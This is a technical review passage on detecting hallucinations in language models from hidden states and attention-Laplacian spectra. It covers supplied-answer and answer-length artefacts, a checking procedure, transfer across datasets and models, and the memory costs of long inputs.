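Some studies report AUROCs above 0.95 for simple hidden-state probes, far above any Laplacian result on models' own answers. But in those studies, the model reads answers from the dataset instead of generating its own, and the dataset pairs each correct answer with a hallucinated one.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets in this way. Logistic regression averaged 0.952 on the best layer, 0.941 on the middle layer, which was chosen without a search, and 0.918 on the last layer. A SAPLMA-style neural network reached 0.919.

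The title refers to the difference between the average hidden state of hallucinated answers and that of correct ones. Projecting each hidden state onto this single direction gave an AUROC of 0.834. Removing the direction from the hidden states reduced detection to chance (0.499). The rest of the probe's accuracy came from many weaker directions, which a classifier can use only if it avoids fitting noise. On the instruction-tuned versions of the models, making the penalty on the weights 1,000 times stronger raised the best-layer AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957. An untuned hidden-state probe is therefore a weak baseline for evaluating a new attention feature.

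Hidden-state probes also gain much less from combining layers. Lee and colleagues averaged the probes from the five best layers and gained 0.002 over the best single probe. LapEigvals gained about 0.07 by using all layers instead of the best single layer. One likely reason is that each layer adds its result to the hidden state it receives. A middle layer's hidden state therefore still holds much of what earlier layers computed, while an attention map shows only what one head did at one layer.

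*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) found similar AUROCs in models compressed to 4 bits per weight, which fit on a consumer graphics card. Linear probes scored between 0.904 and 1.000 on four datasets. These figures are probably a little high, because each is for the best-scoring layer and each test set has only about 80 answers.

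Accuracy on HaluEval depends heavily on the protocol. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small neural network using hidden states was 97.1% accurate in Aiersilan's study and 75.9% accurate in Mi and colleagues' study. Aiersilan gave the model a passage with the relevant facts, followed by a ready-made answer. Mi and colleagues gave it only the question and judged the answer it wrote. Aiersilan's model was compressed, but that can't explain the gap because it had the higher score.

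A small pilot by Lee and colleagues suggests that the two protocols involve different signals. They found the mean-shift direction on supplied TruthfulQA answers, then applied it to 817 answers written by Qwen2.5-7B, where it had an AUROC of 0.477. The corresponding direction for the model's own answers was almost at right angles to the first. A probe trained on a model's own answers can still work, as SAPLMA did in Mi and colleagues' experiments. But an AUROC of 0.95 on supplied answers is weak evidence of the score to expect in use, and it isn't evidence that hidden states beat LapEigvals by 0.1 or more.

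*OpenHalDet*, by Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets with the same prompts, answers and labels. Its detectors with access to a model's internals fall into four groups: consistency between hidden representations, contrastive or subspace methods, hidden-state probes, and features guided by prompts or by changes inside the model. There is no separate group for attention graphs. EigenScore, one of the detectors, uses eigenvalues of the covariance of hidden states across sampled answers, not of a Laplacian. Li and colleagues conclude that access to internals raises the best achievable performance but doesn't ensure robust gains. Their code is open and extensible, so a natural next step would be to add LapEigvals or SinkProbe and compare them with the other detectors on the same data.

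### Combining attention spectra with hidden states

For someone building a detector, attention spectra could add useful information to hidden states. A hidden-state probe usually reads one token at one layer, while LapEigvals summarises the attention received by tokens throughout the text. Every head's output feeds into the hidden states, but the last token's vector is too small to preserve how all the other tokens attended to each other.

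The test by Mitsuzawa and Garreau is weak evidence either way. Their ensemble averages scores over several types of feature, including hidden states and Laplacian eigenvalues, after dropping any type whose distances hardly change with temperature. The comparison below shows the ensemble and the best result for each type on MUCH. These best results include both versions of the distance, and identifying them required the labels.

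| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.624 | 0.516 | 0.754 |
| Best Laplacian result | 0.622 | 0.620 | 0.742 |
| Best hidden-state result | 0.555 | 0.569 | 0.500 |

The ensemble scored 0.002 and 0.012 higher than the Laplacian features for two models and 0.104 lower for the third. It also replaced the scoring rule, which had measured the dip, with one that measures how much the distances vary and how concentrated their changes are. Any of these differences in score could therefore come from the new rule.

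Related work does not answer the question. Mi and colleagues combined each type of feature with the model's self-judgement but did not combine hidden states with attention. Aiersilan describes attention entropy, a measure of how widely the last token spreads its attention, as complementary to a hidden-state probe. First-layer entropy scored 0.866 to 0.941 on HaluEval, where the model had a passage to consult, but the hidden-state probe alone scored at least 0.997, leaving almost no room for improvement. On the other three datasets, where extra information would have been more useful, entropy scored between 0.489 and 0.774.

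Noël's HFER and smoothness metrics combine attention and hidden states through fixed formulas, but a trained probe could learn how much weight to give each.

How much a combination could gain depends on whether the two detectors make the same mistakes. Suppose each has an AUROC of 0.83 and their scores follow bell curves of equal spread. The best weighted sum would then have these AUROCs:

| Correlation between the scores within each class | AUROC of the combination |
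|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 |

Once both detectors have been run on the same labelled answers, computing this correlation separately for hallucinated and correct answers takes seconds. If it is around 0.8, a second detector is hardly worth adding. Attention maps are also harder to obtain than hidden states. Binkowski and colleagues note that running SinkProbe efficiently would need specialised code to avoid storing the full maps.

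A proper test would train three probes on the same answers: one on the spectral features, one on the hidden states and one on both. It would tune each probe's regularization penalty separately on the training answers. It would then report the combined probe's gain over the hidden-state probe, with a confidence interval from resampling the test answers. The test should include SinkProbe's features as well as those of LapEigvals.

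## Checking for answer-length and dataset artefacts

If hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, a detector can reach a high AUROC just by measuring length. A detector that uses attention spectra can easily do this, because nearly every feature computed from them changes with the number of tokens. In some datasets, the wording of the answers also reveals the label.

### How length enters the features

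LapEigvals keeps the *k* largest of *T* eigenvalues, and these depend on *T* even when attention behaves the same way. For example, if a head's eigenvalues follow a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 0.05 at every text length, the 50th largest is about −0.15 among 60 values and about −0.07 among 200. *T* includes the prompt's tokens, so a slightly longer answer shifts the kept eigenvalues only slightly. But the shift affects every head at once, and a probe can add up a thousand small shifts in the same direction.

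If a text has fewer than *k* tokens, filling the empty places with zeros would be a mistake, because the number of zeros would reveal the text's length. The problem is worse for methods that use only answer tokens, because answers are often short. The median supplied answer has 7 tokens in HaluEval, 10 in TruthfulQA and 31 in MedHallu.

LapEigvals removes part of the dependence on length by dividing each column sum by its number of entries. This works well for attention sinks. If later tokens give the first token an average weight of 0.6, its column sum doubles from 60.4 to 120.4 as the text grows from 100 to 200 tokens, but its average only changes from 0.604 to 0.602. The division works less well for ordinary tokens, because each later token spreads its attention over more tokens and so tends to give each of them less. If every token attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, the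 eigenvalue of token 50 falls from −0.006 in a text of 100 tokens to −0.011 in one of 200.

The division also removes most of the growth in the degree matrix's trace that Dahlem and colleagues object to. When attention is spread evenly, the trace is 1.635 for 100 tokens and 1.640 for 200. Their broader point, that the degree matrix ties a token's position to the length of the text, is correct. This dependence comes from individual entries and the top-*k* rule, and the division doesn't fully remove it from either.

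Symmetrised features usually depend more strongly on length. In a plain symmetrised graph, a sink's degree and the largest eigenvalue both grow with the number of later tokens. In GPT-2, Dahlem and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between a second-eigenvalue feature and length. Dividing the feature by the square root of the length overcorrected, giving a correlation of −0.61.

Khazem's Free-Energy Signatures are the most exposed to length artefacts. At $\beta = 0.01$, the partition function is close to the number of tokens, and the entropy is close to the logarithm of that number. A classifier trained on these features therefore receives the text's length almost directly.

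### A high AUROC from length alone

Suppose that every token in every text attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens. Attention then carries no information about whether an answer is correct. The largest directed eigenvalue is 0, and the second largest belongs to the next-to-last token:

$$\lambda = \frac12\left(\frac{1}{T-1} + \frac1T\right) - \frac{1}{T-1} = -\frac{1}{2T(T-1)}$$

This is −0.0013 for a text of 20 tokens and −0.0006 for one of 30. Now take 100 answers in which the hallucinated ones are usually longer:

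| | 20 tokens | 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 45 | 5 |
| **Hallucinated** | 5 | 45 |

Pairing each of the 50 hallucinated answers with each of the 50 correct ones gives 2,500 pairs. The hallucinated answer has the higher eigenvalue in 45 × 45 = 2,025 of them, and the two tie in 450. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (2,025 + 225)/2,500 = 0.90. That is about what LapEigvals scored on TriviaQA, even though the feature here measures only length.

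Comparing only answers of equal length reveals the problem, because all the eigenvalues within each column are identical and the AUROC is therefore 0.5. But this check uses only the 450 pairs of equal length, and each column has five answers with the rarer label. When length and label are strongly correlated, controlling for length takes far more data than measuring an ordinary AUROC.

### The experiment of Dahlem and colleagues

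Dahlem and colleagues built their evaluation around this check. They gave each model a question followed by an answer from the dataset, and computed their features in one pass. In a sample of 300 answers from each dataset, answer length alone detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA.

To control for length, they sort the answers by number of tokens and divide them into groups of equal size. They use the fewest groups for which each has at least 25 pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer, and for which score and length are almost uncorrelated within each group. Then they fit a straight line predicting the score from length in each group and keep only what the line doesn't explain. The final figure is the average of the groups' AUROCs, weighted by their numbers of pairs:

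$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{LC}} = \sum_b w_b\,\text{AUROC}_b, \qquad w_b = \frac{m_b n_b}{\sum_{b'} m_{b'} n_{b'}}$$

Here $m_b$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of hallucinated and correct answers in group *b*. Length itself scores about 0.50 on this measure.

Controlling for answer length lowered AUROCs by up to 0.28. The AUROC fell by 0.13 for conductance in Pythia-160M on HaluEval and by about 0.09 for hidden-state features. It hardly changed for the entropy of the model's output probabilities.

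Dahlem and colleagues say their own features keep an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.84, but this range describes only the better results. Their main table has 45 values for these features (three features in 15 combinations of model part and dataset), and only 15 are 0.62 or higher. Eleven of those are on HaluEval and none are on TruthfulQA, where the best is 0.61. Dahlem and colleagues also chose each feature's direction from the labels, which raises weak AUROCs slightly above 0.5 even when there is no signal.

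The length control is also least reliable on HaluEval. The share of hallucinated answers runs from a few percent in one quarter of the length range to about 99% in another, so most of the usable comparisons come from the middle of the range. Dahlem and colleagues acknowledge this. The features still predicted hallucinations in five newer models of up to 8 billion parameters, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.79 on HaluEval, but the limited overlap in length between hallucinated and correct answers affects those figures too.

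#### Polarity reversal

The signal reversed direction between datasets. On HaluEval, an average of 47.5% of hallucinated answers fell in the third of answers with the lowest conductance, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On MedHallu, 45.1% fell in the third with the highest conductance.

But hallucinated answers are longer on HaluEval (a correlation of 0.70 between length and label) and shorter on MedHallu (−0.21), so a score that simply fell as answers got longer would reverse in the same way. Controlling for length should rule this out, but the direction for conductance was consistent across length groups in only 7 of 12 pairings of model and dataset. The reversal is therefore a good reason to check polarity on every new dataset, but only weak evidence for Dahlem and colleagues' theory of two kinds of attention failure.

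#### LapEigvals remains untested

Dahlem and colleagues give two reasons for not running LapEigvals. It is a trained method, so a fair comparison would require reproducing its whole training procedure, and they consider their orientation theorem to apply to it however well it performs. The first reason is fair, but the second doesn't help here because the theorem isn't about answer length. How much of LapEigvals' accuracy would remain after controlling for length is unknown.

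The closest result they report is for Sriramanan and colleagues' attention score, which uses the self-attention weights that LapEigvals subtracts. After length control, it scored between 0.52 and 0.77. The attention score is untrained and was tested on supplied answers, so this result is weak evidence of how a trained probe would perform on a model's own answers.

### PARALLAX and supplied answers

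*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets, none of them based on an attention Laplacian. The full comparison used Llama-3.3-70B, and a smaller one used 11 other models. Four of the datasets, including HaluEval, MedHallu and TruthfulQA, supply a correct and a hallucinated answer to each question, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that both answers appear in the prompt.

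Their text-only baseline measures how many distinctive words the hallucinated answer shares with the reference answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They conclude that a detector with a similar score may only be picking up differences in wording.

The baseline is a little unfair because it uses the reference answer, which no detector has in practice. A classifier given only the question and the answer under test would be a better control. But answer length alone reached 0.96 on HaluEval without a reference, so the concern about that dataset is justified.

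The more direct evidence comes from DRIFT, their own probe of how hidden states change between layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report results on RAGTruth, a set of answers written from supplied documents and labelled by experts. In their table, most methods have an AUROC near chance, but a probe on how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers scored 0.78, and another detector scored 0.39. These two results contradict their statement that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. With 153 answers of one class and 347 of the other, an AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.055 even if it is computed on all 500 answers, so a weak signal could go unnoticed.

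Some of the low scores may come from the experimental set-up. SAPLMA scored 0.54 on HaluEval's supplied answers, but Aiersilan's linear probes separated such answers almost perfectly. On HaluBench, a dataset of freely written answers, SAPLMA and DRIFT both scored 0.91. The text-only baseline scored 0.77 on HaluBench, although the paper elsewhere reports a score of about 0.50 for it on freely written answers.

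RAGTruth's labels belong to a fixed set of responses, so the "freely generated" answers were apparently written by other systems and then fed to the tested models. LapEigvals is normally applied to a model's own answers, so the RAGTruth results don't show how well it would perform in that setting.

### Which Laplacian results are affected

Several Laplacian studies use HaluEval or TruthfulQA, but most take only the questions.

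| Study | Data | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| LapEigvals, 2025 | HaluEval, TruthfulQA and four others | Tested model |
| SinkProbe comparison, 2026 | HaluEval, TruthfulQA and five others | Tested model |
| Mi and colleagues | HaluEval and three others | Tested model |
| Dahlem and colleagues | HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA | Supplied by the dataset |
| Noël, false statements | Noël's own collection | Supplied |
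| Noël, proofs | Lean proofs | Supplied; valid ones by people, invalid ones by models |
| Noël, tool calls | Noël's own collection | Tested model |

The criticism of supplied answers therefore doesn't apply to the main LapEigvals results. The AUROC of 0.874 on HaluEval with Llama-3.1-8B comes from answers that Llama generated, so the 0.96 for length and the 0.98 for text similarity are not baselines for it. The criticism applies fully to Dahlem and colleagues, and a similar one applies to Noël's proofs, where authorship is correlated with validity.

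*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025), from a team that overlaps with the one behind LapEigvals, found that among a model's own answers, those a judge model labelled as hallucinated were longer and more variable in length, on HaluEval as well as on the main datasets. Simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. Yet neither the LapEigvals nor the SinkProbe comparison includes length as a baseline.

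The AttentionScore results in the 2025 study by Binkowski and colleagues weakly suggest that length doesn't explain everything. AttentionScore probably summed over tokens, which would make it fall steeply as texts got longer. Its AUROC across all layers was at most 0.59 at temperature 1.0, although it reached 0.64 on HaluEval with Llama-3.2-3B at temperature 0.1. Total text length was therefore probably a poor predictor of hallucination in most cases. Answer length could still be a good predictor, since differences in question length would partly hide its effect in the total.

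### A checking procedure

Someone building or judging a detector can run five checks, all on the same training and test answers as the detector itself.

1. Train a probe on length alone. Give it the token counts of the answer and of the whole text, and allow for a relationship that isn't a straight line. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, the hallucination rate was 59% for the shortest fifth of responses, 35% for the next fifth and 97% for the longest. Length alone reached an AUROC of 0.843, and adding confidence and two descriptions of the task raised it only to 0.858. Without the first number, the second would look like a success for the full set of features.

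2. Train a classifier on the text of the question and answer, without the reference answer. If it matches the spectral probe, the experiment gives no reason to collect attention maps. That doesn't prove the signal is an artefact, since some questions really are harder than others and their wording shows it.

3. Compute the AUROC within length groups, with the polarity fixed on the training answers. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports its detector this way, with AUROCs of 0.955 to 0.980 in the four quarters of the length range. Among the longest tenth, the figure was 0.865 ± 0.080 from only 31 answers, so the group sizes matter as much as the scores. If the AUROC falls sharply, retrain the probe on answers matched for length before rejecting the features. A probe that could use length during training may have neglected other information.

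4. Run the shuffled-label test described earlier, repeating the training and the choice of *k* each time. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled only the test labels and averaged the results, which gives about 0.5 for any score. A stricter version shuffles labels only among answers of similar length. This preserves the link between length and label but destroys everything else, so the resulting AUROC shows what the detector can achieve from length. In the example above it would stay at 0.90.

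5. Check a sample of the judge's labels by hand, covering short and long answers and both labels, without looking at the judge's verdicts first. Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that errors unrelated to the detector's score pull its AUROC towards 0.5 but normally preserve the ranking of detectors. For example, if 10% of the answers under each label are wrongly labelled, a true AUROC of 0.85 appears as 0.78. Errors that depend on length are more harmful. A judge that wrongly rejects long answers raises the score of any detector that responds to length, so the error rate should be compared between short and long answers. A hundred checked answers are enough to find a large difference but not a small one: ten errors in a hundred are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

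## Applying the detector to new data, new models and long inputs

A LapEigvals probe works fairly well on new questions that resemble its training questions, but it needs retraining for every new model. Long inputs mainly cause a memory problem, which is much easier to solve for the directed Laplacian than for the symmetrised one.

### New datasets

Binkowski and colleagues trained each probe on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions from one dataset, then tested it on the model's answers to the other five. They kept the model, prompt and temperature the same. The table gives the AUROC of LapEigvals with 100 eigenvalues per head. Bold values are for probes tested on the dataset they were trained on.

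| Trained on | CoQA | HaluEval | NQOpen | SQuADv2 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | **0.830** | 0.790 | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.629 |
| HaluEval | 0.685 | **0.873** | 0.796 | 0.778 | 0.848 | 0.595 |
| NQOpen | 0.656 | 0.792 | **0.827** | 0.748 | 0.843 | 0.564 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.673 | 0.801 | 0.806 | **0.791** | 0.841 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA | 0.702 | 0.813 | 0.818 | 0.773 | **0.889** | 0.522 |
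| TruthfulQA | 0.590 | 0.552 | 0.529 | 0.569 | 0.631 | **0.829** |

A LapEigvals probe trained on CoQA scored 0.786 on TriviaQA and 0.629 on TruthfulQA. These scores are 0.10 and 0.20 lower than those of probes trained on the dataset they were tested on, which scored 0.889 and 0.829. Training on CoQA instead lowered the scores by 0.14 and 0.27 for AttnEigvals, and by 0.20 and 0.22 for AttnLogDet.

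The other combinations are less favourable to LapEigvals. The next table gives the average performance loss compared with a probe trained on the test dataset. "The other four" are HaluEval, NQOpen, SQuADv2 and TriviaQA.

| Transfer | LapEigvals | AttnEigvals | AttnLogDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the other four | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| From CoQA to the other four | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| From the other four to CoQA | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
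| From any dataset to TruthfulQA | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| From TruthfulQA to any dataset | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| All 30 combinations | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

LapEigvals had the highest AUROC of the three probes in 22 of the 30 combinations and the lowest in the other eight, all involving TruthfulQA. Its scores of 0.522 and 0.529 are the two lowest of any probe in the experiment. TruthfulQA has at most 164 test answers, too few to distinguish 0.522 from chance (0.5), although Binkowski and colleagues write that LapEigvals consistently beats chance.

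They suggest that TruthfulQA's small size or uneven classes may explain the poor transfer. A small training set could explain why probes trained on TruthfulQA transfer badly, but not why a probe trained on thousands of TriviaQA answers fails on TruthfulQA. The type of error may matter more. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, and a model that repeats a popular myth may attend differently from one that guesses at an obscure name.

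A threshold may fail to transfer even when the AUROC does not drop. If every score rises by the same amount on a new dataset, the old threshold will flag too many answers, so a user needs some labelled answers from the new dataset to reset it.

In a harder test, Deng and colleagues trained detectors on six benchmarks and tested them on a seventh, using the same language model throughout. The benchmarks cover question answering, mathematics, programming and tool calls. The ordinary trained detectors, including an adapted LapEigvals, averaged between 0.637 and 0.680. InterrogateLLM, which has the model reconstruct the question from its answer and needs no labels, averaged 0.715. On an unfamiliar kind of task, a good training-free method may therefore work better than a detector trained on labels from other tasks.

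### New models

LapEigvals has one feature for every combination of layer, head and eigenvalue rank. With 100 eigenvalues per head, that makes 102,400 features for Llama-3.1-8B, 67,200 for Llama-3.2-3B and 128,000 for Mistral-Nemo. Because these counts differ, a probe fitted to one of these models can't be used on another.

Having the same number of heads wouldn't be enough to transfer a probe between models. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have 1,024 heads, but the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with the parameters that read their outputs, leaves the model's answers unchanged but swaps the two heads' features. A probe would then apply the weights it learned for each head to the other.

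The adaptation of LapEigvals by Deng and colleagues, described earlier, avoids both problems. It takes the same number of layers from every model, at matching relative depths, and summarises each layer's heads by their mean and standard deviation. It also replaces the directed Laplacian with a symmetrised one, but transfer doesn't require this change, because the largest directed eigenvalues could have been averaged over heads in the same way.

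Deng and colleagues used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. They trained each detector on two families and tested it on the third. The table gives the average AUROC over all eight models and seven benchmarks.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC on an unseen family |
|---|---|---|
| CHORD | Hidden states | 0.804 |
| InterrogateLLM | Generated text, no training | 0.715 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.518 |
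| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | 0.516 |
| Mass-mean probe | Hidden states | 0.507 |
| Adapted LapEigvals | Attention maps | 0.498 |

The adapted LapEigvals did no better than chance when applied to a new model. Its features contain some signal, since it scored at least 0.637 on new benchmarks when the model stayed the same. A more likely explanation is that the relationship between these features and hallucination differs between models. Nobody appears to have tested the original eigenvalues on a new model, and little can be inferred about them from this result.

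Hidden-state probes fail to transfer between models even when the models' hidden states have the same length. In a pilot with three such models, each with about 8 billion parameters, the three hidden-state probes in the table worked well on the model they were trained on but performed close to chance on the others.

Noël found a milder version of the problem with a single statistic. A threshold that was 94.1% accurate on proofs with Llama-3.1-8B was only 49% to 52% accurate with three other models. Noël attributes this to differences in scale and estimates that about 50 labelled examples are enough to recalibrate. Recalibrating a threshold can't rescue the adapted LapEigvals, whose AUROC is at chance. (Khazem reported much better transfer for Free-Energy Signatures, but those figures were inconsistent with the main results.)

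CHORD, which Deng and colleagues designed for this task, uses hidden states instead of attention maps. It cuts them into blocks and treats each combination of layer, token and block as a node in a graph. A small neural network learns relations between the nodes from how far apart they are and how similar their contents are. Training repeatedly holds out one source model and favours updates that also help on that model. Without this step the AUROC fell to 0.727, and without the learned relations it fell to 0.708, so CHORD needs both to clearly beat InterrogateLLM.

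Part of CHORD's success may come from its labels, because Deng and colleagues count a refusal to answer as correct, and refusals are probably easier to recognise than errors. But a simpler experiment also suggests that relations between tokens transfer better than hidden states. A classifier trained on raw hidden states scored 0.47 to 0.52 across five pairs of models, while one trained on hidden states combined according to the distances between tokens scored 0.62 to 0.67. A redesigned attention detector might benefit from the same idea. For now, a LapEigvals user has to collect labelled answers from each new model and retrain the detector.

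### Memory for long inputs

Memory becomes a problem because attention maps grow with the square of the text's length. For Llama-3.1-8B, storing all the maps at 16 bits per weight takes

$$1{,}024 \times T^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes}$$

The model's own parameters take about 16 GB at the same precision. The last column of the table assumes 32 bits per number, because adding thousands of small weights at 16 bits would cause rounding errors.

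| Tokens | All maps | Maps of one layer | Column sums and diagonals, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 GB | 64 MB | 8 MB |
| 8,000 | 131 GB | 4.1 GB | 66 MB |
| 32,000 | 2.1 TB | 66 GB | 262 MB |

Processing one layer at a time and then discarding its maps helps, but the directed Laplacian allows a much larger saving. Computing its eigenvalues takes only the column sums, $c_i$, and the self-attention weights. The position of a weight within its column doesn't matter, so a program can add each row to a running total and discard it. For the three-token example used earlier, the calculation goes as follows:

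| After row | Running column sums | Self-attention weights so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.7, 0.3, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 1, 0.3, 0.3 |

Dividing the final sums by 3, 2 and 1 and subtracting the self-attention weights gives −0.233, −0.1 and 0, as before. The method suits text generation because each new token adds one row to the attention matrix. SinkProbe uses only the column sums.

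A symmetrised Laplacian doesn't allow this shortcut. Its degrees are easy to compute, since each is $\tfrac12(1 + c_i)$, but its eigenvalues also depend on which tokens are connected. Two maps with the same column sums and diagonal can have different Fiedler values, as earlier examples showed. A program must therefore keep the whole matrix, or recompute it each time an iterative method multiplies by it. Pooling the heads limits the memory to one matrix per layer, which takes 128 MB for 8,000 tokens at 16 bits. At that length, the eigendecomposition's running time is a bigger obstacle than memory.

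LapEigvals could still be inaccurate on long texts even if the memory problem is solved. In their 2026 comparison, Binkowski and colleagues discarded responses that exceeded a limit of 2,048 tokens. The top-*k* rule's dependence on length also matters more in long texts. The 100th largest eigenvalue is near the median in a text of 200 tokens but in the top 1.25% in a text of 8,000. Using evenly spaced percentiles instead of the top 100 values would avoid this mismatch, but it needs testing.

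### Fused attention kernels

Most current software computes attention with a fused kernel such as FlashAttention, a GPU program that combines the steps of the computation and never stores the full attention map. It processes the earlier tokens in blocks. For each query, it uses each block to update a running sum of the exponentiated scores and a running weighted sum of the value vectors, then discards the block's scores.

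In the first example of an attention map, "Emma" had scores of 2, 0 and 1 against "Who", "wrote" and itself. After the kernel processes a block containing "Who" and "wrote", the total is 8.39, which would give "Who" a weight of 0.88. The score of "Emma" against itself then raises the total to 11.11 and lowers the weight for "Who" to its final value of 0.67. By then the kernel has discarded the score for "Who", so it has no finished row of weights to return.

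Researchers usually get around this by using a slower implementation that stores the attention maps. Noël, for example, ran the models with a software option that returns every map. This is practical for short texts, but storing the maps for long ones again takes too much memory.

*FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) describes exact ways to compute detector statistics without building the map. They rely on a number that the kernel can save for each row, the logarithm of the total of the exponentials, written $\ell_i$. Any single weight can then be recovered from its score:

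$$a_{ij} = \exp(s_{ij} - \ell_i)$$

For "Emma", $\ell$ is 2.408, and $\exp(2 - 2.408)$ gives the weight of 0.67 again. The self-attention weights need only one such calculation per token. The column sums need a second pass, which adds up, for each token, the weights that later tokens give it. This pass compares queries with keys again but doesn't mix the value vectors again, so it should add roughly half of attention's original arithmetic.

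*FlashAttention with Statistics* notes that H2O, a method for saving memory during generation, already uses similar column sums to select which tokens' stored keys and values to delete. A production version of LapEigvals or SinkProbe could therefore adapt existing techniques.

### Sliding windows, linear attention and mixtures of experts

With a sliding window of *w* tokens, the directed eigenvalues still exist, but an early token receives attention from at most *w* tokens, including itself. The 2025 formula still gives the correct average because it divides by the number of non-zero entries. Dividing by the number of remaining tokens, as the 2026 formula for sink scores does, would make the average far too small. If a token near the start of an 8,000-token text receives an average weight of 0.05 within a window of 1,000, the 2026 formula would give about 0.006.

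The window also prevents the first token from acting as a sink for the whole text. In a symmetrised graph, it creates a bottleneck whether or not the answer is correct. If one splits a text of *N* tokens in the middle, fewer than *w* tokens in the second half can attend to the first. The Fiedler value of the plain Laplacian is therefore below $2w/N$, which is 0.06 for a window of 1,000 and a text of 32,000 tokens. (Noël's proofs were mostly too short for Mistral's window to restrict attention, so they don't test this.)

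Linear attention is a bigger change. It replaces the exponential of the score with a product of two transformed vectors, $\phi(q_i) \cdot \phi(k_j)$. The model can then compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary instead of comparing each pair. It doesn't store an attention map, although one can still calculate the implied weights in the basic version. Many newer versions also decay the summary or overwrite parts of it. Their implied weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so the eigenvalue limits derived earlier no longer hold.

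Some models combine both kinds of layer. Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba released in 2025, uses linear attention in three of every four layers. LapEigvals would get its usual features from only the remaining quarter, which could lower its accuracy because it depends heavily on combining layers.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their feed-forward components, called experts. They can still use ordinary attention, so the attention maps remain available, but the signal may change. With a Qwen model of this type, Noël found that the standardised difference between valid and invalid proofs fell from about 3.0 to 1.6 and that spectral entropy became the strongest statistic. Noël suggests that this reflects how the model chooses its experts, but spectral entropy doesn't measure that choice, and one model isn't enough to establish the pattern.

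### Open and closed models

Deng and colleagues ran their adapted LapEigvals on older Llama and Qwen3 models, and also on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Ministral 3, whose documentation dates from 2026. At least some layers of these models therefore provide usable attention maps. A model with downloadable weights may still have layers that don't, so a user should check its layer types before planning a detector.

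Companies that offer closed models generally return text and sometimes token probabilities, but not attention weights, so only the companies themselves could apply LapEigvals to those models. An outside user could instead pass a closed model's answer through an open model and examine the open model's attention. That attention would show how the open model processed the answer, which may differ from how the closed model produced it, so the probe would need to be trained and tested on answers processed the same way.
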